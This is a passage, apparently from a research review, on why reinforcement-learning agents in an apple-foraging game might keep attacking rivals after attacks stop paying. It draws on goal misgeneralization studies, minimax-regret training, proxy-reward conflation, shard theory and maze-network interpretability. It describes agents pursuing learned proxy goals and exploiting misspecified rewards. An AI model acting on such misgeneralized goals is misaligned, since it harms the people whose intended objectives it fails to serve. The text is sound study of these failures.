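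Idealised versions of the three kinds of agent should therefore behave as follows, if each shot carries a small cost:

| How the agent chooses | Apples become worthless | Removing a rival yields no extra apples |
|---|---|---|
| Cached action values | Keeps tagging | Keeps tagging |
| Stored predictions of apples eaten | Stops | Keeps tagging |
| Planning with a corrected model | Stops | Stops |

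The test would mostly confirm what the designers of a model-free agent already know, because the result follows from how the agent works. It would be more informative for agents when we don't know how they choose actions, such as large networks that may have learned to plan during training.

### A proposal for testing machines

Schulz and Scheuber describe a machine version of the devaluation test but do not report running it. They want to know whether compulsivity, the repetition of an action despite its unwanted consequences, comes from weak goal-directed control or excessively strong habits.

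In their design, an agent learns through reward which response to give to each cue. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. They test both copies without feedback so that neither can learn during the test.

Schulz and Scheuber don't think this behavior alone would prove much, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. They also propose checking whether the agent has learned which response earns which outcome, and silencing the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response.

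If an agent's habits are too strong, it should ignore devaluation only after long training, still know what each response earns, and become sensitive to devaluation again when the link is silenced. If its goal-directed control is weak, it should ignore devaluation even after brief training, know less about what each response earns, and remain insensitive to devaluation when the link is silenced.

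The last check requires an agent whose habits and plans run through separate parts. The Gathering agents have no separate parts to silence, because a single network turns the map directly into action values. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one module that retrieves habits, another that predicts the results of actions, and a third that weighs the two. But the researchers compiled its 571 habits from earlier studies and datasets, so silencing them would reveal nothing about attacks learned through reward.

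Language models pose a further problem because the text they trained on already describes how habits work. A model could keep responding for a worthless outcome because that is how such text describes habits. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose a "told copy", the same model given a written description of the training instead of the training itself. If the told copy also keeps responding, the result can't show that the training produced the habit.

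An earlier experiment by Schulz and Scheuber suggests how to test the repetition account as well. In each pair of identical copies of a small language model, both copies performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs.

In a version that tests attacking, one copy of the agent would gain apples by tagging. A second copy would make the same tags and receive as many apples, but the apples would arrive at times unrelated to its tags. If repetition alone creates the habit, both copies should keep tagging when researchers later let them choose freely, but if stored values create it, only the first copy should.

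## What a fixed policy does when cues and payoffs come apart

An agent whose weights no longer change may keep attacking because it learned to respond to the wrong feature of the game, such as the sight of a rival instead of the supply of apples. In the experiments closest to this case, which involve other actions such as collecting keys or following a guide, agents kept doing what had helped them in training after it stopped helping.

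### Skill without the right goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new setting but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on. An agent that does nothing sensible in the new setting is incompetent, which is a separate failure.

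Langosco and colleagues make "acts capably" precise by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were reacting by a fixed rule to whatever lay in front of it. The agent counts as goal-directed if the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after the starting point had moved. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and doesn't naturally fit games with several agents.

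Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that is easier to apply to a game like Gathering. To count as goal misgeneralization, a model must fail at the intended task in the new setting, do well at some other task there, and still be capable of the intended one. They call a model capable of a task if it could become good at the task with little extra tuning compared with learning it from scratch. When they turned one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as incompetence. Their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

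Suppose A, trained at L = 0.2, arrives at the rich patch with L = 1.2. If it fires at walls and misses the apples, it is incompetent. If it walks up to B, tags B reliably, eats efficiently between tags, and would need only brief retraining to leave B alone, it meets Shah and colleagues' definition.

Neither definition covers neutral attacks. With the apples pooled at L = 0.2, A can tag B constantly and still perform the intended task perfectly. To call persistent attacks goal misgeneralization, an experimenter has to set up the game so that attacking worsens the attacker's performance on the intended task.

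Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new setting, and there must be a proxy, something that correlated with reward in training but no longer does in the new setting. Removing rivals is such a proxy for an agent trained under scarcity. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee the failure, because it also depends largely on which of several equally successful solutions a network tends to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favor proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that occur more often.

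*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper, points out that a better model of the world can make a planning agent's behavior worse if the agent has a biased idea of what is rewarding, because it then plans more competently for the wrong goal. For example, a planner that had come to count removed rivals as a benefit would tag B more efficiently if it predicted B's movements better.

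### Three rules that scarce training cannot separate

At L = 0.2, with each agent keeping its own apples, A could have learned any of these rules:

- **Always attack:** tag any rival in range.
- **Attack when scarce:** tag a rival in range if there seem to be few apples.
- **Attack when it pays:** tag a rival in range if doing so raises A's own return.

In training, all three make A tag B every time B comes back, and all three earn 5 apples per 30 steps. They differ only in other settings:

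| Setting | Always attack | Attack when scarce | Attack when it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.2, own apples (training) | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| L = 1.2, own apples | Attacks | Stops | Stops |
| L = 0.2, pooled apples | Attacks | Attacks | Stops |
| L = 1.2, pooled apples | Attacks | Stops | Stops |

More training at L = 0.2 would not help, because every additional episode fits all three rules equally well. To find out which of the rules A follows, researchers have to look at its behavior on the other patches.

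The pooled patch at L = 0.2 looks exactly like the training patch. With frozen weights, A could stop tagging there only if something it observes, such as its own score or a team color, indicates that the apples are pooled, and only if it learned in training what that sign means. Without such a sign, we can't infer anything about A's rule from continued tagging there.

Agents trained the same way can also learn different rules. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in a simpler maze with 100 agents. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between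 a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

They attribute this to the way computer images represent yellow, as red plus green, which lets an agent find a yellow line by looking for either color. On a plain black background, about half the agents preferred a red line and half a green one. Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

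A single trained agent can't show how scarcity training affects attacking, because one copy of A might always attack while another attacks only when apples look scarce.

An agent's own routine can also lead it to stop using the cue it should rely on. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows this with a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which of two goals earns 1 point; the other loses 1 point. The agent can remember the signal. But once it always takes one path after green and another after purple, its location is enough to identify the right goal, and it can forget the signal. When Suau and colleagues added ice that made agents slide from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the right goal. *Breaking Habits*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, cites five other studies that found evidence of it.

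An attacking agent could similarly learn to attack without checking whether food is scarce. For example, a sign at the start of each episode might show whether apples are scarce, and A might learn to seek out B on poor maps and keep away on rich ones. B would then come within range only on poor maps, so A could attack whenever B is in range without checking the sign. If researchers then started A next to B on a rich map, A might attack, even though it had trained on many rich maps.

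### Keys, shields and a bad guide

The closest analogue to an instrumental attack is Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from an earlier proposal. The agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest. Only opening chests earns reward, so keys, like tags in Gathering, are useful only as a means to reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and an agent with a key could easily find a chest to open.

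In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still detoured to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. The game shows collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

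*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) reports the same failure in its own version. The agents trained mainly with 3 keys and 10 chests and were tested with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent in the test never needs more than 3 keys, so the average number it carries directly measures pointless collecting. That average was high under the same training conditions that produced low reward.

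This is good evidence that an action can persist after it stops being useful, even if it never earned reward itself, but weaker evidence that agents will keep taking such an action when it leads to large losses. In the original experiment the discount factor was 0.999, so a detour of 20 steps reduced the value of the next chest by only about 2%. A loses 2.5 of the 15 apples it could have eaten when it tags needlessly at L = 1.2, so training would have a larger mistake to correct if it ever included such a patch.

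Shah and colleagues designed Monster Gridworld, where the useful action is defensive. The map starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase the agent. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 for each monster attack, but if it holds a shield, colliding with a monster destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are therefore valuable only while monsters remain.

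Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always around during the first 25 steps, but after that trained agents have often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25 steps kept gathering shields after step 25 and ate fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

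The failure was partial, since agents with the shortest training did shift some effort to apples. Their behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters." Similarly, an agent that learned to attack under scarcity might attack less on a rich map than on a scarce one, but still more than an agent trained on the rich map. For combat training, episode length could matter as much as the choice of maps. If each episode ends while rivals are still fighting over the last apples, the agent never experiences the quieter period that follows.

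The third case shows that an agent can fail to change its behavior even when it can observe its losses. The agent must visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each wrong one, and its observations include its past rewards. In training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot left.

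Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, doing far worse than if it had acted at random. It still navigated around obstacles as well as before. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the 2022 paper that introduced the agent, lists memory and a built-in bias towards attending to the expert among the ingredients the agent needed to learn from others. The agent's training therefore encouraged it to track its partner, and never included a partner that was consistently wrong.

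An attacker that can see its own apple count could fail in the same way. A falling count helps only if the agent has learned to stop tagging in response. If every tag in training led to more apples later, the agent had no chance to learn what to do when a tag doesn't.

Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to misgeneralize, so the examples show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The anti-expert case is better evidence on frequency because it appeared in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. Except in Tree Gridworld, where the agent never stops learning, these tests measured behavior without further training, as a test of a frozen attacker would.

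### How many peaceful episodes are enough

If training never separates the rules, the obvious remedy is to include some episodes that do. The most encouraging result comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end. It learned to run to the end and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. The network's value estimates and its policy responded to different features of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

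Measuring such a failure requires a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard *CoinRun* agent trained with the coin at the end of each level still got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy of always moving right got it in 55.50%, so the agent was mostly running into coins by accident. An attack rate on a rich map needs a similar comparison.

The variety also has to be of the right kind. Langosco and colleagues took a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner and let its position vary within a region around that corner. Agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues found that a modest range was enough in CoinRun, where agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find them anywhere in the level.

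Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured what share of training levels must distinguish the proxy from the real goal. They tested shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%. With ordinary training, agents in Keys and Chests, and in a game where the cheese is usually in the corner, kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In a game where the cheese is usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% found in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every game.

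They also prove that training may not remove the wrong goal if only a small share of levels separates it from the intended one. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels separates the goals, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training that stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible return can therefore stop at this policy when α is no larger than ε.

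The apple patch shows how weak the pressure can be. Suppose 2% of A's training episodes take place on a rich patch (L = 1.2) and the rest on a poor one (L = 0.2). The best policy tags B only on the poor patch and averages 5.2 apples per 30 steps. A policy that always tags loses 2.5 apples on the rich patch, or 0.05 on average, which is 1% of its return. If 10% of episodes are rich, the average loss is 0.25 out of 6 apples, or about 4%.

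Longer training helped somewhat. In the dish game, agents that saw separating levels 0.1% of the time gradually stopped misgeneralizing when ordinary training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of the better training methods.

A cue's prominence also matters. In the same game, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observations and the cheese's position once. When they encoded the dish only once, ordinary training worked fairly well even if separating levels were rare. Each additional encoding made the agents more likely to go for the dish. A rival is also a prominent cue, whereas an agent has to judge scarcity from the number of apples or how quickly they return. If that comparison holds, training favors "always attack" over "attack when scarce."

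Peaceful episodes can teach A to leave rivals alone only if A meets a rival it can tag and tagging lowers its reward. A rich map without rivals can't teach this, because A simply eats under all three rules. Neither can episodes in which the game ignores attacks, as it did for the foragers in Neural MMO. Tagging doesn't lower A's reward when the apples are pooled at L = 0.2, so those episodes would need an explicit penalty per shot to be useful.

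### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Researchers may not know in advance which levels separate the rules, or may have only a few such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied a method that searches for them using regret, the gap between the return an agent gets in a level and the best return possible there. During training, a second program, the adversary, picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. The method aims to make the largest regret as small as possible, an objective called minimax regret.

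In the apple patch, an agent that always tags has no regret when the patch is poor (L = 0.2) and a regret of 2.5 apples when it is rich (L = 1.2). The adversary would therefore keep presenting the rich patch, however rare it was in the original mix. If the agent then stopped tagging, its regret on the poor patch would rise to 2 apples, and the adversary would switch back to that patch. An agent has no regret on either patch only if it tags on the poor one and not on the rich one.

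Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the levels available to the adversary, as long as the policy's observations identify the level. The guarantee doesn't extend to changes the adversary cannot make. If the adversary can vary the yield but not how the agents share their apples, the agent could keep attacking once the apples are pooled, even though attacks then lower its return.

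In practice, the methods mostly did better than ordinary training. One version of the adversary stores high-regret levels and replays them, and another also makes altered copies of them. In the corner game, all the versions worked when the share of separating levels was 1%, while ordinary training failed. When the adversary knew the true regret, the version that makes copies worked in all three games at every share of separating levels above zero.

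The true regret is rarely known, however, so researchers usually estimate it as the gap between the agent's current return and the highest return it has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, the copying adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. With only three chests in the maze, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate missed much of the true regret.

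An adversary looking for needless attacks could make the same mistake. If A has tagged B in every episode on the rich patch, A's best result there is 12.5 apples, and its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is 2.5. The adversary could detect this regret only after random exploration produced some peaceful episodes. Researchers could avoid the problem by training a separate peaceful agent on each map and comparing A's return with that agent's.

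### Where attacking differs from collecting

Attacking is harder to learn than collecting keys, because a rival moves and the agent has to learn to aim, whereas it only has to walk over a key. Leibo and colleagues thought this was why smaller networks attacked less. If agents favor proxies that are easy to learn, attacking looks less likely than key collecting to become one. But this mainly affects whether an agent learns to attack at all. Once it can aim, "always attack" is still simpler than "attack when apples are scarce," because the agent doesn't have to check the supply.

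The difficulty of aiming also makes a low attack rate after transfer ambiguous. A screen full of apples may look so unfamiliar that the network no longer tracks B properly. A would then attack less because it had lost a skill, and its attack rate might rise again with a little practice. To check this, researchers could record how many of A's shots hit, and test A on a map that looks unfamiliar but still has few apples. If attacks drop there too, the unfamiliar look is the likelier explanation.

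The two environments differ most in what the agent can see. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests, the whole maze is visible, so the agent has all the information it needs to stop collecting. Agents in Gathering see only part of the map and can't tell from a single view how fast apples grow back. If every episode starts with a full patch, poor and rich maps look the same at first, so an agent that responds only to its current view can't treat them differently until the apples start to run out.

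If A can never tell the two patches apart, always attacking may be its best policy. Tagging gains 2 apples on the poor patch and loses 2.5 on the rich one, so it gains apples on average unless more than 44% of episodes are rich. Adding 10% peaceful episodes would not change the best policy.

Minimax regret would not solve this either. Without knowing the yield, A would minimize its worst-case loss by tagging B in 44% of their meetings, and would then lose about 1.1 apples per 30 steps on either patch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to cases like this, but the extended guarantee permits an additional loss, which could be the full 1.1 apples for an agent moved to rich patches only.

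Persistent attacks by such an agent would show a lack of information rather than a wrongly learned goal. Displaying the yield on screen only after training wouldn't distinguish the two, because the network would never have learned what the display means. Researchers would have to show the yield throughout training and vary it, with rivals in range at both high and low yields. If A still attacked at high yields after that training, missing information would not be the reason.

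## Whether attacking comes to be valued, and in which contexts

An agent that can see how fast apples grow back might still attack on a map with plenty of them if training had made removing rivals attractive in itself. Agents that learn values while attacking for food do learn to assign a high value to removing a rival. But that value is a prediction of how many apples the agent will get, and an agent that is still learning can correct it. Researchers disagree about whether training also produces something closer to a preference for attacking itself, and about the situations in which that preference would appear.

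### How removing a rival earns a high score

In the apple patch at L = 0.2, A eats 0.2 apples per step while B is away and 0.1 per step beside B. With γ = 0.99, the 25 steps of B's absence are worth 4.44 discounted apples, compared with 2.22 if B had stayed and A had simply eaten. Removing B therefore raises A's expected return by 2.22 before A has eaten any of the extra apples.

The update rule passes this score back to the tagging steps. Suppose A already values B's removal at 4.44 but still gives the last tagging step a value of 0. That step earns no reward, so with α = 0.1 its value rises to 0.1 × (0 + 0.99 × 4.44 − 0) = 0.44. Each further tag raises the value by a tenth of the remaining gap, so it approaches 4.40. The first of the five tagging steps ends up at 4.23, because it comes five steps before the first extra apple.

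Many current agents combine a critic, which estimates values, with an actor, which picks actions. After each step, the learning method adds the reward to the critic's discounted new estimate and compares the sum with the old estimate. If the sum is higher, the actor becomes more likely to repeat its last action. Suppose that early in training the critic's estimate is 2.22, the value of A continuing to eat beside B. A then removes B with a shot, and the estimate jumps to 4.44. A becomes more likely to fire again, just as if the shot had earned a reward, although it hasn't eaten anything.

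This still doesn't make attacking an end in itself. At L = 1.2, A eats 0.5 apples per step with or without B, so the 25 steps are worth 11.1 either way and an accurate critic assigns no credit for removing B. An agent that attacks only to get apples would stop once its estimates were accurate and each shot lowered its return, whereas one that valued removals as an end would keep tagging B and give up apples to do so.

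With frozen weights, an outdated estimate of the reward for tagging is hard to distinguish from valuing removals for their own sake, since either would make A fire. Even a devaluation test would not distinguish them in a simple model-free agent, which would keep tagging in either case.

### Paying for the kill itself

A designer can turn attacking into an end by rewarding kills directly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function mixes what the designer wants for its own sake with what merely leads to it. They write r for the true reward of a state and V* for its value, meaning how much more future reward than average it promises under the best policy. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant,

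r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V*

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Their main example has three states. In the first, the agent receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. The second gives a reward of −1 per step and leads to the third, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start. The best policy is to always move on, which gives an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, or 0.97 when M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

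Suppose the designer sets the reward for the second state to 5, as encouragement, instead of −1. An agent that stays there gets a proxy reward of 5 per step, while one that moves on averages 1.03. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

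The proof covers only this example. The paper predicts similar failures in environments where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, while a state leading to them is easy to revisit but gives a reward well below the average. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent must climb a ladder to reach a key. One agent, trained on a reward function learned from human feedback, stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

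Marklund and colleagues don't discuss kills, but a bonus for kills is a clear case of rewarding a means to an end. On the poor patch, each tag gains A 2.0 apples without a bonus, so adding one speeds up learning without changing the best policy. A designer who watched only this patch would notice nothing wrong. On the rich patch, each tag loses A 2.5 apples, so any bonus worth more than that makes constant tagging the best policy. If the apples are pooled at L = 1.2, each tag reduces the pair's total by 15, so A's bonus would have to exceed 15. If they are pooled at L = 0.2, any bonus would be enough.

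The damage in the apple patch is limited because food is always within reach. With a bonus of 3, A would tag constantly and still eat 12.5 of the 15 apples available to it. A could lose much more in a game where rivals keep reappearing near the start and most of the reward comes from a rare event, such as finishing a long journey to a new food source. Counting the kill bonus, an agent might then earn the most by staying near the start to attack rivals and never making the journey.

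If the designer drops the bonus when moving A to the new map, A's old estimates will still include it. With a bonus of 3, A's estimate for the last step of tagging would be about 7.4 instead of 4.4, so A would have more to unlearn.

Designers can speed up learning more safely with a 1999 method by Ng and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues cite. It adds rewards without changing which policy is best. In the apple patch, this would mean rewarding A when B disappears and penalizing A when B comes back, with the amounts adjusted for discounting so that a full cycle adds nothing to A's total discounted reward.

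A kill bonus can also arise unintentionally. In a common form of reward learning, people compare short clips of an agent's behavior, and a program infers a reward function from their choices. If one clip ends with B gone and the other with B still there, a person who knows the game may prefer the first, although neither clip shows A eating. The program then treats B's removal as rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by their future value, the standard method learns that value as the reward. They also cite work on evolved reward functions, which often reward useful means to an end because this speeds up learning, so evolution could make attacking rewarding in the same way.

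### Shard theory

None of these routes applies to an agent like A, whose designers reward it only for apples and never change the reward. Shard theory, a research program that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022, offers an account of how even this agent could come to value attacking.

In shard theory, a shard is a learned computation that influences decisions in particular contexts. Its proponents give the example of a baby that gets a lollipop into its mouth. The taste of sugar strengthens whatever brain activity came just before it, such as the activity that made the baby reach for a red disc in the middle of its view. The next red disc triggers the same reaching. If crying brings lollipops closer, crying grows stronger too, and the two behaviors join into a larger shard. Random movements that happened to precede the sugar also grow somewhat stronger, but they don't continue to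 because they don't reliably lead to sugar.

According to shard theory, reward changes an agent but does not necessarily become what the agent pursues. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, a commentary on the theory, lists two main sources of confusion, one of which is why an agent trained to maximize reward would merely repeat what reward had strengthened. Proponents answer that training can only strengthen computations the agent already carries out. Once strong, these computations run whenever their context appears, whether or not a reward follows.

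A was trained on poor patches, where firing at a rival near the last apples reliably led to more food. A should therefore have an attacking shard that responds when a rival and contested food are both present, and a foraging shard that responds to apples within reach. The proponents describe shards as bidding for actions, a metaphor for how strongly each one raises an action's probability.

On a rich map, we would expect A to attack most when the scene resembles its training, such as when B stands beside a small cluster of apples, even if there are many more nearby. It should attack little when B crosses open ground with no apples in view. Nearby apples should also make A more likely to forage, so it might attack less on a rich map without having learned that attacking no longer benefits it.

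According to the theory, early experience also matters a great deal, partly because a strong shard affects what the agent encounters next. An agent that tags every rival it meets rarely learns what sharing a rich patch is like.

### One overall goal instead

Others expect that, with enough training, an agent will develop something close to a single overall goal. If A's goal is to eat as many apples as possible, it should stop attacking when attacks cost it apples, provided it can tell that they do. If its goal is to remove rivals, it should attack everywhere.

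These views and shard theory lead to different predictions in two settings. In the first, the patch is visibly rich, but B stands beside a small cluster of apples, as rivals did in training. In the second, B is still on its way to a poor patch, no apples are in view, and tagging B early would leave A more to eat.

| What A sees | Shard theory | Goal: eat the most apples | Goal: remove rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
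| Familiar scene, attacking pays | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Familiar scene, attacking is costly | Attacks | Stops | Attacks |
| Unfamiliar scene, attacking pays | Rarely attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Unfamiliar scene, attacking is costly | Rarely attacks | Stops | Attacks |

The argument for a single goal is that training favors whichever policy earns the most reward. As an agent's tasks become more varied, fewer proxies correlate with reward in all of them, so agents that aim at reward itself should gain an advantage. This argument is somewhat convincing for agents with very broad training, but much less so for A, because A's training on poor patches never separated the two goals.

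### Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for learned goals inside networks that play simpler games. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately in CoinRun, where the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. They compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

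They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back after passing through. But the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

The same could happen in an agent that attacks. Its critic might assign a high value to having no rivals nearby, while its actor fires at anything that moves like a rival. A high critic value for "B removed" would not prove that this value drives A's shots. If the actor's weights were frozen, correcting the critic would not stop the shots, because the critic does not directly affect which action the agent picks.

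The most detailed study of this kind, from Turner's group, is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It analyzed one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

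Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, so the agent had to choose. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the split to the cheese in steps, and from the split to the cheese in a straight line. The agent's choice therefore depended in part on the context.

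The straight-line distance is the most relevant to shard theory. If the agent's behavior depended only on how soon it could reach the cheese, only the number of steps would matter, since it can't walk through walls. But even among mazes with the same number of steps, the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, according to an earlier post on these experiments, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023). Team members each recorded their predictions during the project to guard against hindsight, as Turner, writing as TurnTrout, explains in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*.

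The team expected the agent to be less likely to choose the cheese when the split lay farther from the corner, but found the opposite. In a follow-up analysis, they dismissed that result as a statistical artifact. They found strong evidence that the number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner matter, but only weak evidence for the straight-line effect. The corner's influence is therefore the best supported. In one maze, the agent took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

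Mini and colleagues also looked for the agent's goal inside its network. About halfway through, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and 11 of them tracked the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the agent's preferred action at the split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the preferred action changed in 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze, though some places were hard to steer it to.

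In another experiment, the researchers measured how the cheese's presence changed the network's activity. When they subtracted that change, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar change for the corner made the agent more likely to go there. Both interventions still worked when combined, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the agent partly separately, as shard theory predicts.

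A reader of the earlier post objected that the cheese channels might hold only the agent's belief about where the cheese is, not its motivation. Turner replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent to a target, so changing where the agent locates the cheese also changes its motivation. The objection still limits what the edits can prove, because Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese's contribution often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Even a hungry animal doesn't approach food it can't see. But a belief about location doesn't explain why cheese near the corner attracts the agent more, so some other part of the network must make the cheese's influence depend on context.

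The maze results also don't show that a means can become an end. Training rewarded reaching the cheese, and the corner was where the cheese had been during training. Keys and Chests, where agents collected keys they couldn't use, is closer to attacking in that respect, but these studies didn't examine that agent's internals.

Researchers could apply the same methods to Gathering by finding channels that track the rival, B, erasing B's contribution to them, and checking whether A stops firing but still forages well. A might stop firing only because it could no longer see B, so they would also need to hold B's signal fixed while varying the apples' contribution. If A's decision to fire changed with the apples' contribution, attacking would depend on context in the way shard theory predicts.

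### Objections to shard theory

Critics complain that the theory is vague. It has no agreed, precise definition of a shard, no standard procedure for finding one in a network, and no account of how competing shards combine to produce an action. Almost any result could then seem to fit. If A attacks on a rich map, one could say its attacking shard was active, and if it doesn't, one could say its foraging shard was stronger.

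The maze team's recorded predictions partly answer the objection, since at least one was tested and proved wrong. Another answer is to define a shard, and one proposal defines it as a direction that recurs among the weight changes made during training. Finding such directions takes a lot of memory and may not work, but it might be reasonable to try on a network as small as those in Gathering. For a test of attacking, the simplest remedy is to write down beforehand which scenes should trigger attacks and how much the attack rates should differ.

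It is also unclear how much shard theory adds for simple agents. Any policy responds to what the agent observes, so it is no surprise that the attack rate varies with the scene. Shard theory makes the stronger claim that attacking and foraging are partly separate influences, which researchers could weaken one at a time. If weakening one always damaged the other, the theory would add little to the explanation that A had learned the wrong cue.

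The outcome is harder to predict when an agent can reflect on its own values. Under shard theory, some shards can plan, and these should gain influence over the ones that only react. Critics ask why the process would stop there. If the most goal-directed shard eventually takes control, the agent ends up with one overall goal, and shard theory would describe only an early stage of training.

*Shard Theory*, an overview of the program, suggests that sophisticated shards may instead negotiate with one another, and that this could explain how people's values change when they think about morality. Proponents add that people can reflect and still hold many values. Someone with a drinking problem may avoid bars because other values prevail beforehand, yet drink once a glass is within reach. Critics reply that what is true of people may not be true of machines. Proponents accept that a compromise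 between shards does not settle how the agent will act in situations unlike those that formed the shards.

Gathering agents can't reflect in this way, but a more capable agent might. Suppose it could predict that fights would waste time on a rich map, and its foraging shard steered it away from rivals. It would then hardly ever attack, although its attack rate near rivals could be as high as ever. An experimenter could check by placing a rival next to the agent.

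## How fast attacking is unlearned when training continues

If A keeps learning on the rich patch, it should eventually stop making attacks that lose it apples. How soon depends on the learning method and on how firmly earlier training established the attacks. With the most common family of methods, an agent that almost always attacks can take a very long time to change, even if it learns from the exact reward for each action.

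### A policy with two actions

Policy-gradient methods change an agent's policy in whatever direction most increases its expected return. Suppose that whenever A meets B, it either attacks or forages, and a single number z sets the odds. The chance of foraging is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = 0, A forages half the time, and when z is large and negative, it almost always attacks. Let D be how much more return A gets from foraging than from attacking. D stays constant, which assumes that B neither learns nor fires back.

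The expected return is the return from attacking plus qD. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the return rises with z at the rate Dq(1 − q). With a learning rate of h, each update therefore raises z by hDq(1 − q). Multiplying by q(1 − q) again gives the change in q itself:

dq/dt = h D q² (1 − q)²

Here t is the number of updates. A small q slows learning in two ways. An action that A rarely takes has little effect on A's expected return, and when the odds are extreme, a change in z barely changes what A does.

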